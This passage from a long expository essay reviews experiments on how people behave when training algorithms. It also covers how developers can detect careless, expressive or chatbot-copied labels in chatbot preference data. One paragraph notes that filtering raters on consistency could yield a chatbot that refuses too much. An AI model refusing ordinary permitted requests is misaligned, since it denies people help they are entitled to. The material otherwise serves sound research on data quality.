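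The deciders' expectations of one another may also affect their choices. Those who shared the training, and those who trained for another pair, guessed what an algorithm trained by other people would choose in three test cases. Across these groups, people's own rate of selfish choices was about nine percentage points higher for each additional selfish guess. The link was not significant among people who supplied 1% of the data. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people without influence needed no further excuse. But the estimate was 5 points for that group and 8 for the one-in-two group, and with about 30 people in each, the two are statistically indistinguishable. Causation could also run the other way, if selfish people assume that everyone else is selfish.

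### When the algorithm will decide for someone later

Telling people that their data will affect somebody else is an obvious way to make them take training more seriously. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) tested this in a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, with the same 30 choices and kind of algorithm. All deciders trained an algorithm for their own pair or a later one, and some learned that their choices would also help decide what a pair in a future session received. In another version, the decider and receiver would also get a share of the future pair's earnings.

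Neither change had a significant effect on how selfishly people chose. But deciders picked more equal splits when there was a 50% chance that the experimenters would swap the decider's and the receiver's payments from the algorithm's choice, although selfish choices still earned deciders more on average. They were least selfish when they faced this possible swap and also had a financial stake in a future pair. The published version, by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, reaches the same main conclusion.

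The companion experiment's null result supports the step reading of the pivotality experiment. Deciders in the one-in-two version shared the algorithm's training, and their choices also affected what a second pair earned. Either difference could have made them more selfish. Affecting a future pair changed nothing in the companion experiment, so sharing is the more likely cause.

Deciders who learned that a future pair would live with the results of their training did not change their choices, which is less encouraging for anyone hoping that raters' concern for users will keep them careful. But that pair was only two people, and a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users. Experiments that measure how hard paid workers try as the benefit to others grows are a better guide to whether the number of users matters. A rater who relies on the chatbot for medical or legal questions faces something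 like the swap, but a single label barely changes the answers that rater will get.

### Giving up money to teach an algorithm fairness

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people were less willing to take the money offered to them in the ultimatum game when they were training an algorithm. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often reject small ones because they seem unfair.

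The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies, so they were more like online raters than the Frankfurt students were. Each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person, but the source made no significant difference to the responses. Some participants learned at the start that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from them.

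In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected low offers ($3 or less) more often than those who were not. They gave up very little money by doing so, because the researchers paid out only 5% of one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. A later session would pay three times as much, so participants may have rejected low offers to get better ones then.

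A second experiment, with about 335 people, tested this by telling one group that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who weren't training an AI. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, reports similar results from another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI.

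An instrumental motive should have weakened as the benefit moved from the participants to strangers and then to nobody in the study. Some people may have imagined the AI being used elsewhere, but the pattern better fits an expressive motive, in which people find it satisfying to turn down a bad offer when an AI is learning from it, whatever happens next. Feeling watched could have had the same effect, since only the people training an AI saw the webcam. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) quotes Kool as suggesting that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

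These experiments did not test whether people behave differently when their responses are a small share of the training data. Treiman and colleagues told people that their responses would train an AI, but not how it would learn, and the instructions they describe give no figure for how much one person's responses would count. Someone who reads "your responses will train an AI that you will meet later" could reasonably expect to be its only teacher. The results therefore describe people who may have thought they had a lot of influence, and we don't know whether they would have given up money to supply 1% of the data. Treiman and colleagues do mention one case with many teachers. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist and sexist messages, even though each user was one of many, and the account was offline within 16 hours.

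The two teams' findings can be reconciled. In St. Louis, it made no difference whether people were training an AI for themselves or for others, and in Frankfurt it made no difference whether sole trainers affected their own pair or another one. People in St. Louis behaved differently if they were told that an AI was being trained, which every Frankfurt decider already knew. Frankfurt deciders behaved differently if they were told that someone else was training the algorithm too, which nobody in St. Louis seems to have been told. People may behave better when they see themselves as the algorithm's teacher, and feel less like its teacher when they learn that others are training it too.

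### Habit and intuition

The effect of training an AI can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI came back to play again, knowing that their responses would not train anything. They still rejected more unfair offers than people who had never trained one, which Treiman and colleagues call a habit. If careless habits last in the same way, a rater who learns to skim on a huge project may still skim on a small one where each label matters a lot.

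Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, studied how much thought people put into these choices. In the earlier experiments, the AI was learning to make offers, so rejecting a low one could be both principled and profitable. In the new experiments, the AI was learning to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to the AI they had trained. The most profitable strategy was to accept every offer, which would earn money now and train the AI to accept low offers later. People still rejected unfair offers in all three experiments, and Treiman and colleagues infer that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

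This is good evidence against calculated self-interest. It is weaker evidence that people acted without thinking, because someone who wanted a fair AI and had thought about it at length would also have rejected the offers. But if people did act on intuition, a developer could not tell from how long a rater took whether the rater had sided with the indignant tenant out of sympathy or boredom.

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to notify people when they train AI on their behaviour. The team's latest study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), examines how these notices might alter the data, for example because people who agree to AI training differ from people who refuse. This is a concern for ratings from ordinary chatbot users, who can often choose whether to contribute. Users might give better ratings if a notice made them feel like teachers, but mentioning the other 900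 million users might give them the excuse that the Frankfurt deciders seem to have used.

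## Whether paid online workers try harder when their work matters more

Rating chatbots is repetitive paid work, so other repetitive paid work is a closer comparison than elections or games about sharing money. In several experiments, economists kept the task and the pay the same and changed what workers believed their work was for, or how much good it did. They didn't tell workers what share of a total they supplied, but the experiments still show how workers respond when each piece of work does less good, which is how dilution is supposed to reduce care.

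### Labels for cancer research and labels for the bin

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the US and India through Mechanical Turk to label medical images. Each image contained 90 cells, and workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of each one, which took about five minutes per image. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

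Some workers watched a video that thanked them and explained that they would be marking tumour cells, because researchers had more images than they could label themselves. Others marked the same cells but heard only that these were "objects of interest". The rest heard the same neutral description and a warning that nobody would record their labels, which they had to acknowledge again in a quiz before starting.

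| | Told it helps cancer research | Told nothing | Told the labels will be discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

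Chandler and Kapelner conclude that telling workers the purpose of the task increased how much they labelled but not how accurately. They estimate that it raised the share of people who labelled five or more images by 8.5 percentage points and changed accuracy at two pixels by less than one point. They also conclude that telling workers their labels would be discarded reduced accuracy, by about 7 points, but not quantity, where the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

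Their accuracy estimates count every image equally, whereas the table counts every worker equally and gives less clear-cut results. In the table, workers who knew the purpose were 2.5 points more accurate than those who were told nothing, a difference of more than twice the standard error, judging by the reported spread. The workers whose labels would be discarded were only 3.7 points less accurate. So knowing the purpose may have made the typical worker slightly more careful without improving the work of people who labelled many images, while discarding labels seems to have reduced accuracy most among those people. Raters label hundreds of items, so they are more like the workers who labelled many images.

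The accuracy figures also leave out everyone who quit before finishing an image. More people quit when they knew that their labels would be discarded, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that these people would have done worse work than those who stayed. If so, the effect of discarding labels on accuracy is larger than the figures show. Having a purpose may have kept some less careful workers who would otherwise have left.

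Labels that nobody records also can't be rejected for being inaccurate, and Chandler and Kapelner mention this as a reason for the drop. A survey at the end supports that explanation. On a five-point scale, workers whose labels would be discarded rated the task's meaning at 3.44, about the same as the 3.54 from workers who were told nothing. Those who knew the purpose rated it 4.37. Only people who finished the job answered, but the survey suggests that discarding the labels reduced workers' reason to fear checks more than their sense that the task was meaningful.

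A label among thousands still has at least as much influence as a discarded one, so the discarded labels give a rough idea of the most harm that lost influence could do on a job like this. That harm was modest, since workers who knew that their labels had no use and that nobody would check them still marked 88% of cells within five pixels. Accuracy at two pixels fell by 14 points once a worker had labelled more than ten images, twice the drop from discarding labels, though people who went on that long may have been hasty from the start. The harm could be greater for feedback raters, because a rater saves much more time by skipping a legal check than these workers saved by clicking carelessly.

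### Ten times the benefit for the same effort

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *What Motivates Effort?*, directly compared benefits of different sizes. They paid 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. About 550 workers saw each of the 18 versions of the instructions, which differed essentially in one paragraph.

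| What the instructions promised | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing for a higher score | 1,521 |
| Nothing, but "please try as hard as you can" | about 1,750 |
| 1 cent to the worker per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 |
| 10 cents to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,918 |
| 1 cent to the worker per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 10 cents to the worker per 100 points | 2,175 |

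Workers scored 25% more when the Red Cross earned a cent per 100 points than when nobody earned anything. At 10 cents per 100 points, the average worker raised $1.92 for the charity instead of about 19 cents, but the scores differed by only 11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

If workers cared about how much the charity received, they would have responded to the higher rate. If a worker values a cent for the Red Cross at some fixed fraction of a cent for themselves, multiplying the donation by ten multiplies the worker's reward by ten, whatever that fraction is. When DellaVigna and Pope multiplied the workers' own pay by ten, from 1 cent to 10 cents, scores rose by 7%. Multiplying the donation by ten should have had about the same effect in their model, because they estimate that workers got almost no reward from pressing keys itself. The score would then have risen from 1,907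 to about 2,045, which is 127 points more than the workers actually scored. Each average has a standard error of about 30 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Warm glow fits better, because a worker who gets a fixed amount of satisfaction from each point scored for charity will work harder than for nothing, but no harder at 10 cents than at 1 cent. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts, mostly in economics and psychology, to forecast the results. On average, the experts were almost exactly right about the 1-cent donation but wrongly thought the 10-cent donation would add about 80 points.

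The task may be a poor way to detect any motive, since even a tenfold rise in the workers' own pay made little difference. Workers may have been unable to move their fingers much faster. A better test would use work that people readily do more of when the pay goes up.

### When the employer gains more

For *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2021), DellaVigna, List and colleagues paid 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers $1.60 each to check 40 mailing addresses of University of Chicago alumni, then asked them to check up to 20 more. On average, workers checked 3.8 more addresses with no extra pay, 8.4 at 1 cent per address, 9.7 at 2 cents and 12.6 at 4 cents, so how much they did depended heavily on pay.

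The researchers also told some workers that each address they checked saved the university 5 cents in wasted postage, and told others that it saved 10 cents. Those who heard the higher figure checked 0.7 fewer addresses, with a standard error of 0.4, which practically rules out any worthwhile increase. By contrast, doubling the workers' own pay from 2 to 4 cents added 2.9 addresses.

In a similar experiment, 300 people did two hours of data entry in an office and were then asked to stay longer. Telling some of them that the extra data was "really valuable to us" added about two minutes, which could easily be due to chance. Paying 25 cents a minute raised the average extra time from 2.5 minutes to 15.6. This experiment was less precise and could have missed an increase of up to about six minutes.

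In the same team's largest office experiment, 446 temporary workers stuffed envelopes over a day in 20-minute batches, mostly with fundraising letters for charities. They produced 10% more when a charity was going to send the letters than in a training batch that they knew the researchers would throw away. When a donor promised to match the money raised, increasing the average envelope's value to the charity from 30 to 60 cents, output rose by only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Paying workers 20 cents per envelope instead of a fixed sum raised output by 12%.

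DellaVigna and colleagues estimate from these results that workers behaved as if each useful envelope paid them about 14 cents extra, and that they gave essentially no weight to how much money it raised for the charity.

The comparison with discarded envelopes has a different weakness from the one with discarded medical labels. Workers were not free to be sloppy during training, because research assistants counted the envelopes and inspected a sample after each batch. But the training batch always came first, straight after lunch, and people may have worked slowly because it was practice. Some of the 10% difference could therefore come from workers warming up.

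Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014), in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, avoided that problem by giving different people different reasons for the same work. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou to type survey answers into a database for two hours. Some were told that an important project needed the data. Others were told that it had already been entered and one researcher wanted it done again, by an assistant who made it clear that she thought this was pointless. Students who thought the work was needed entered about 14% more. The assistant's attitude alone would discourage most people, so the difference probably reflects more than the usefulness of the data.

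The table sets these effects beside the effects of pay.

| Work | Some use or benefit instead of none | A larger benefit | Pay for each unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key presses (DellaVigna and Pope) | +25% | +0.6% for ten times as much | +33% for 1 cent per 100 points |
| Envelopes (DellaVigna and colleagues) | +10% | +1.7% for twice as much | +12% for 20 cents |
| Extra addresses (DellaVigna and colleagues) | Not tested | 0.7 fewer addresses for twice as much | 4.6 more addresses for 1 cent |
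| Data entry (Kosfeld and colleagues) | +14% | Not tested | +8% for 1 yuan per survey |

Kosfeld and colleagues also tried to find out why usefulness matters. In some sessions, they promised a smiley-face button to whoever entered the most data. The prize raised output by 19% when the work seemed pointless, but had no further effect when it seemed important. They had expected this if important work and a prize both motivate people by letting them think well of themselves or look good to others. Students who already felt good about doing important work would then have less to gain from a prize. If raters are motivated in the same way, dilution will reduce their care only if it makes the job seem less worth doing.

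### Feeling dispensable

People may also try less hard because they think others will get the job done without them, even if the job is important. Psychologists use the term social loafing for trying less hard in a group than alone. A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Karau and Williams found that loafing was common across many kinds of task. *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution* (Rashid, Ling and colleagues, 2006) summarises their explanation, which is that people contribute more when they believe their effort matters to the group's results, when others can identify their contribution, and when they like the group.

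*Is Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* reports a controlled experiment that applied a related idea to teams making decisions using computers. The experiment varied team size and whether members sat together. The results fit a theory that people do less when they feel submerged in a group or isolated from it.

Raters on a large project could easily feel both. But many loafing experiments pool everyone's work so that nobody can tell who did what, which removes the fear of getting caught and the sense of being needed. On a labeling project, though, a developer can trace each label to the account that submitted it. Loafing research is therefore a better guide to projects where nobody checks individual labels than to projects with regular reviews.

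The website MovieLens is more like a labelling project because it learns from its members' ratings which films to recommend. In 2006, its members, all volunteers, submitted about 30,000 ratings a week. In an earlier study, Ling and colleagues emailed members to encourage them to rate more films. Members contributed more when the message reminded them that their ratings were unique, as the theory of loafing predicts. But they contributed less when it told them how valuable their ratings were to themselves or to others. Rashid and colleagues suggest that members may have resisted being given a reason to help.

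In their own experiment, Rashid and colleagues put the information on the website instead. They showed each of 160 members a list of 150 films, with between half and three smiley faces beside each film. For most members, the faces showed how much a rating would improve recommendations for somebody. For a control group, they showed only how likely the member was to have seen the film. Members who saw how valuable their ratings would be rated 10.5% of the films, compared with 6.8% in the control group, and they were more likely to rate films with more faces.

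This is the clearest evidence here that people respond to how much good their work does, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on pay and charity, because the members were choosing between films. Someone with time to rate 15 films might as well pick the most useful ones, even if raising the value of all 150 would not make them rate any more. The faces also made the comparison easy, whereas most workers in the address experiment had no way of knowing whether 5 cents was a lot. But the envelope workers saw both values and hardly responded.

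Members rated 16.1% of films when the ratings would help fans of genres they liked, and 8.6% when the ratings would help fans of genres they didn't like. The second figure may be lower partly because members had no opinion about some of the films. The figure for ratings that would help the whole site fell in between, so members were not simply more willing to help a small group than a large one. A rater might likewise take more care over questions from people like themselves than over questions from the general public.

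People sometimes contribute less when there are fewer other contributors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that when a block cut many people off from Chinese Wikipedia, those who could still reach it reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. A theory based on feeling dispensable predicts the opposite, because each remaining person had become harder to replace. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the social benefits contributors get from being part of a large group. The encyclopedia had also lost readers, which would have discouraged anyone who cared about how many people they were helping. Most raters get no recognition from colleagues or users, so the social explanation probably doesn't apply to them, but a rater who hears that a chatbot has lost half its users might well care less about the work.

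Telling people about others' contributions also shows them what is normal. In *Social comparisons and contributions to online communities*, another experiment on MovieLens, members learned how many films the median user had rated. Those below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%. Those above it reduced theirs by 62%, even though learning that most people did less should have made them feel more necessary. Telling raters how large a project is might therefore change their behaviour by revealing how much other raters do, separately from any effect of the project's size.

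### Whether a label is used and how much it adds

Paid workers in these experiments did more when their work had some use than when it had none, but hardly responded to how much use it had. Similarly, among people training an algorithm, sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. Raters on a large project already share the work with many people, and the developer uses their labels. If these results apply to raters, reducing a rater's share from 5% to 0.05% should therefore make little difference. In the care formula from the discussion of voting theories, the influence benefit would be close to zero even at 5%, and care would stay near 0.50 however large the dataset grew.

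The experiments can't rule out a small concern for others that matters only when a lot is at stake. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that workers valued an extra dollar for a charity at −1 cent, with a standard error of 4 cents, so the true value could easily be 1 cent. At that rate, an envelope that raises 30 cents would be worth 0.3 cents to the worker, too little to notice. But in the earlier example of tenancy questions, the same degree of concern made one of 10,000 labels worth 90 cents to the rater. The rater would need to know roughly how much good the label does. Few do, though a specialist on a small project might have some idea.

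The experiments also told workers that each envelope or address had a definite value. Telling a rater that their labels make up 0.05% of a dataset is much vaguer, and the rater might conclude that the labels make no difference. Dilution would then have the same effect on effort as discarding the work. The rater would sometimes be nearly right, for example when several raters label an item with an obvious answer and the majority decides.

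Most of these jobs were also short. Chandler and Kapelner's workers spent about 17 minutes on average, and DellaVigna and Pope's spent ten. Raters may work on the same project for months, which gives them more time to lose interest in its purpose, but also more reason to worry about losing the job.

The most serious problem is that nearly all of these experiments measured how much work people did, while a developer needs to know how well raters judge. Someone who enjoys helping to improve a chatbot could feel that they have helped each time they submit a label, whether or not they read both responses. In the medical image experiment, knowing the purpose clearly affected how many images people finished but had at most a slight effect on how accurately they marked the cells. Warm glow could therefore keep raters working on a huge project even if they become less careful.

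## Signs of careless, expressive and dishonest labels in preference data

A developer who can't watch raters read has to judge their care from the data they produce. The simplest checks compare a rater's labels with known answers or with the same rater's earlier work, or measure how long the rater took. Later checks compare raters with one another and look for answers that came from a chatbot.

### Gold items and the clock

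Gold items, the test items with known answers that developers mix into ordinary work, are good at catching raters who never read, but they often miss raters who only sometimes skim. Someone who clicks at random between two responses has only about a 5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right. A rater who guesses on one item in five and gets 95% of the others right has about an 85% chance of passing the same test. Tired people who sometimes skim are probably more common than people who never read.

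Gold items also need clear answers, but skimming does the most harm on close calls. A rater who reads only far enough to spot a glaring fault will pass every time. Developers can make the test harder by choosing items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, for example because the better response is shorter or less flattering. Gold items can also help reveal expressive labelling. If raters choose a wrong response more often when it sides with a wronged tenant than when it is equally wrong but dull, their feelings are probably affecting their choices.

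Dishonest raters may do well on gold items. Someone who misreports to please a reviewer has no reason to do so when everybody agrees on the answer. Passing the work to a chatbot may even improve a rater's score. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models can answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people can.

A very short time per item is a useful sign of carelessness. Two 300-word responses take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who clicks after four seconds can't have read both in full. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 gave unusually fast completion as a sign. An answer that arrives too fast probably had little thought behind it,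 whether or not a chatbot was involved.

Slow work is harder to interpret, because the rater may have read carefully, taken a break or consulted a chatbot. An expressive rater may also take as long as a careful one. A housing lawyer might find the mistake in the tenancy answer in twenty seconds, so it makes more sense to compare each rater's speed with their own usual speed on texts of similar length than with a single time limit for everyone.

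### Repeated items and swapped positions

Showing raters the same item twice works on close calls, where the developer has no known answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answer, and suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

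The table below shows how often different raters would pass two tests. It assumes that raters who read the items get 95% of gold items right and give the same answer to 85% of repeated items.

| Rater | Gets at least 8 of 10 gold items right | Gives the same answer on at least 14 of 20 repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads everything | 99% | 98% |
| Guesses on one item in five | 85% | 70% |
| Guesses on every item | 5% | 6% |
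| Always clicks the longer response | Never, if the longer response is right on half of them | Always |

Repeated items are somewhat better than gold items at finding raters who guess part of the time, but most of these raters would still pass. A stricter pass mark would catch more of them but also fail more of the careful ones. With only 20 repeats, a developer can learn more by averaging over all raters than by judging each one.

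A developer can find raters who favour one side of the screen by repeating items with the positions swapped, or without any repeats by randomising which response appears on the left. If raters click left without reading on a share s of items, and otherwise ignore position when choosing, they will click left on 50% + s/2 of all items, so a figure of 56% would suggest that they did this on 12% of items. The developer should calculate the figure for each rater, because people who favour the right would cancel out people who favour the left. With 500 labels from one person, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 12% habit but not a 3% one.

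Careful raters can show order effects too, because they may judge the second response by the standard of the first. Order effects, like failed repeats, are a better sign of carelessness on easy items than on close comparisons.

### What inconsistent ratings reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Raters in both datasets gave scores instead of choosing between two responses, so the results are only a rough guide to labels based on such choices.

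The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person gave them to very similar items and they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but that figure appears to include different responses to similar prompts, which a consistent rater could score differently because one response was better.

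The clearest cases are 44 in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people no plausible basis for a preference. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgements people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

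These categories are less distinct than they sound. The researchers classified each case largely by its content, so it is not surprising that they counted every inconsistency about greetings as a non-attitude. A bored rater moving the slider at random could have left the same scores. Inattention is easier to recognise in a case where the chatbot repeated the user's message and the rater scored it 47 once and 1 another time. Because the researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

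PluriHarms shows when inconsistency is likely to average out. It includes pairs of prompts that make much the same request in different words. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because some raters' scores rose and others' fell. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding raters won't remove a difference that most of them share. Part of that drop may be reasonable, though, since "rapidly increase reactivity" sounds more like sabotage than "maximize reactor power output".

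Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters skew harm judgements in a particular direction. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied within random groups of the same size. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference.

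The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

The researchers also report that filtering reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the reported 18.6% seems to be the two counts added together. Reversing even 11% of verdicts would matter in a safety dataset, though some close verdicts would probably change no matter which half of the raters a developer dropped.

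A more serious problem with using this ratio to filter raters is that strict raters may score well partly because of how the ratio works. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 will look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones. A developer who filtered on the ratio could therefore lose careful but lenient raters and end up with a chatbot that refuses too much. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

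Their other results suggest that the inconsistency didn't come from just a few bad workers. It varied gradually from person to person, and age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it. It also persisted among people who passed attention checks, so a project that relies on gold items alone could miss most of it.

### Why agreement is hard to interpret

Suppose two raters label each item, and earlier tests showed that careful raters agree 80% of the time. On a new project, they agree only 73% of the time. If a share r of labels are random, both labels on an item are careful with probability (1 − r)². Otherwise, at least one is random and the two match half the time. The expected agreement is therefore

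0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − r)²

Setting this equal to 0.73 gives (1 − r)² = 0.767, so r is about 12%.

The calculation assumes that the new items are as hard as the old ones. Suppose careful raters agree on 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. They will agree 80% of the time if a third of the items are hard, and 73% of the time if 57% are hard. So the same drop could occur even if nobody answered at random.

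A shared habit can also produce it. Suppose a share h of raters always click the longer response, which careful raters prefer half the time. These raters always agree with one another and agree with careful raters half the time. If careful raters agree with one another 80% of the time, the expected agreement between two randomly chosen raters is 0.8 − 0.6h + 0.8h².

| What happened | Size needed for 73% agreement | Agreement on easy items |
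| --- | --- | --- |
| Some labels are random | 12% of labels | 81% |
| The items got harder | Hard items rise from 33% to 57% | 90% |
| Some raters always click the longer response | 14% or 61% of raters | 80% or 75% |

Measuring agreement on easy items separately would show whether the work had only got harder, because careful raters would still agree on 90% of them. To tell random answers from a habit of picking longer responses, the developer would also have to check whether the labels had shifted towards longer responses.

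The same agreement rate can fit two different shares of raters who always click the longer response, because agreement falls as a few raters adopt this habit and rises again once most have. If three quarters of raters had the habit, the whole workforce would agree 80% of the time, the same rate as a workforce of only careful raters. A project that rewards raters for agreeing with each other could therefore make an already common shortcut more common while its quality figures improve.

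Agreement is also a poor measure of expressive labelling. If most raters enjoy siding with the tenant, they will agree in preferring the indignant response. If their sympathies are divided between tenants and landlords, they will disagree, which will look like carelessness.

### When the whole workforce changes

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* concerns another change that agreement checks would miss. Raters who spend months reading about abuse or suicide might start to favour responses that comfort the user immediately over ones that also suggest getting help. If raters on the same project shift in the same way, they will still agree with each other. Testing the reward model on held-out labels won't reveal the problem if the same people provided those labels.

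In the paper's invented example, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting response. This raises the overall preference for that response by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for an evenly matched pair. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

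A developer could look for such a change by checking whether preferences drift during a session or as a rater's share of distressing prompts rises. Another sign would be many raters' preferences changing at the same time, especially on emotional topics. A new rulebook or model could also cause this, so the developer would have to rule those out. Showing some raters the same comparisons every week would help, since the responses would not change.

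The paper contains no data from raters, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see much worse material than most people who compare chatbot answers. Its planned pilot study would examine three versions of a public language model for the style of comfort that strained raters might favour. Finding that style wouldn't prove strain caused it, because a company might have chosen a warm tone.

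### When raters ask a chatbot

To detect chatbot use, the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey mostly relied on features of the writing, such as a generic style or close similarity between workers' answers. These features may help with a written critique, but a choice between A and B looks the same whether or not the rater copied it from a chatbot.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs no text from raters. Raters who copy from the same chatbot will agree with one another, so scoring raters on agreement alone would reward copying. The developer instead has a chatbot label the same items and tests whether raters agree with one another more than its answers predict. If the chatbot prefers the indignant tenancy answer, two careful raters who spot the legal error will both disagree with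 the chatbot on that item, while two who copied it will share no such disagreements. The method reveals less on easy items, where careful raters and the chatbot all choose the same response.

Estimates of how many workers use AI vary. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used it for a task that involved summarising text, which chatbots do well. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants said they had used it to help with written survey answers. The participants were about 800 people on Prolific, a popular research platform, according to Stanford GSB.

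In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used AI to help with at least one written answer. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

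The most direct evidence on AI use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to records of 712,930 submissions. It found that 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but that ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of submissions. The share of assisted submissions showed no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

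21 people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Removing them would have cut the rate from 1% to 0.4%, so finding a few heavy users may be more useful than inspecting everyone's work for traces of AI. But existing checks weren't finding them. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI and had a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't cover.

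The true rate may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and three quarters of the people who donated them also used other AI services. The rate may also be higher in professional labelling than in academic surveys, because AI help was more common in submissions that paid more and took longer. A specialist who spends an hour comparing two financial analyses has more to gain from a chatbot than someone answering a short questionnaire.

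Even a small share of labels copied from a chatbot could be worse than the same number of guesses, because the copied labels add the chatbot's preferences to the data. A model trained on them could learn to write responses that the chatbot would rate highly.

### Spam on contractor projects

Reports from labelling companies confirm that some paid raters break the rules, but not how many. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. The work included evaluation tasks, and the project's rules banned ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The dismissals don't show what share of rule-breakers the company or its vendors caught.

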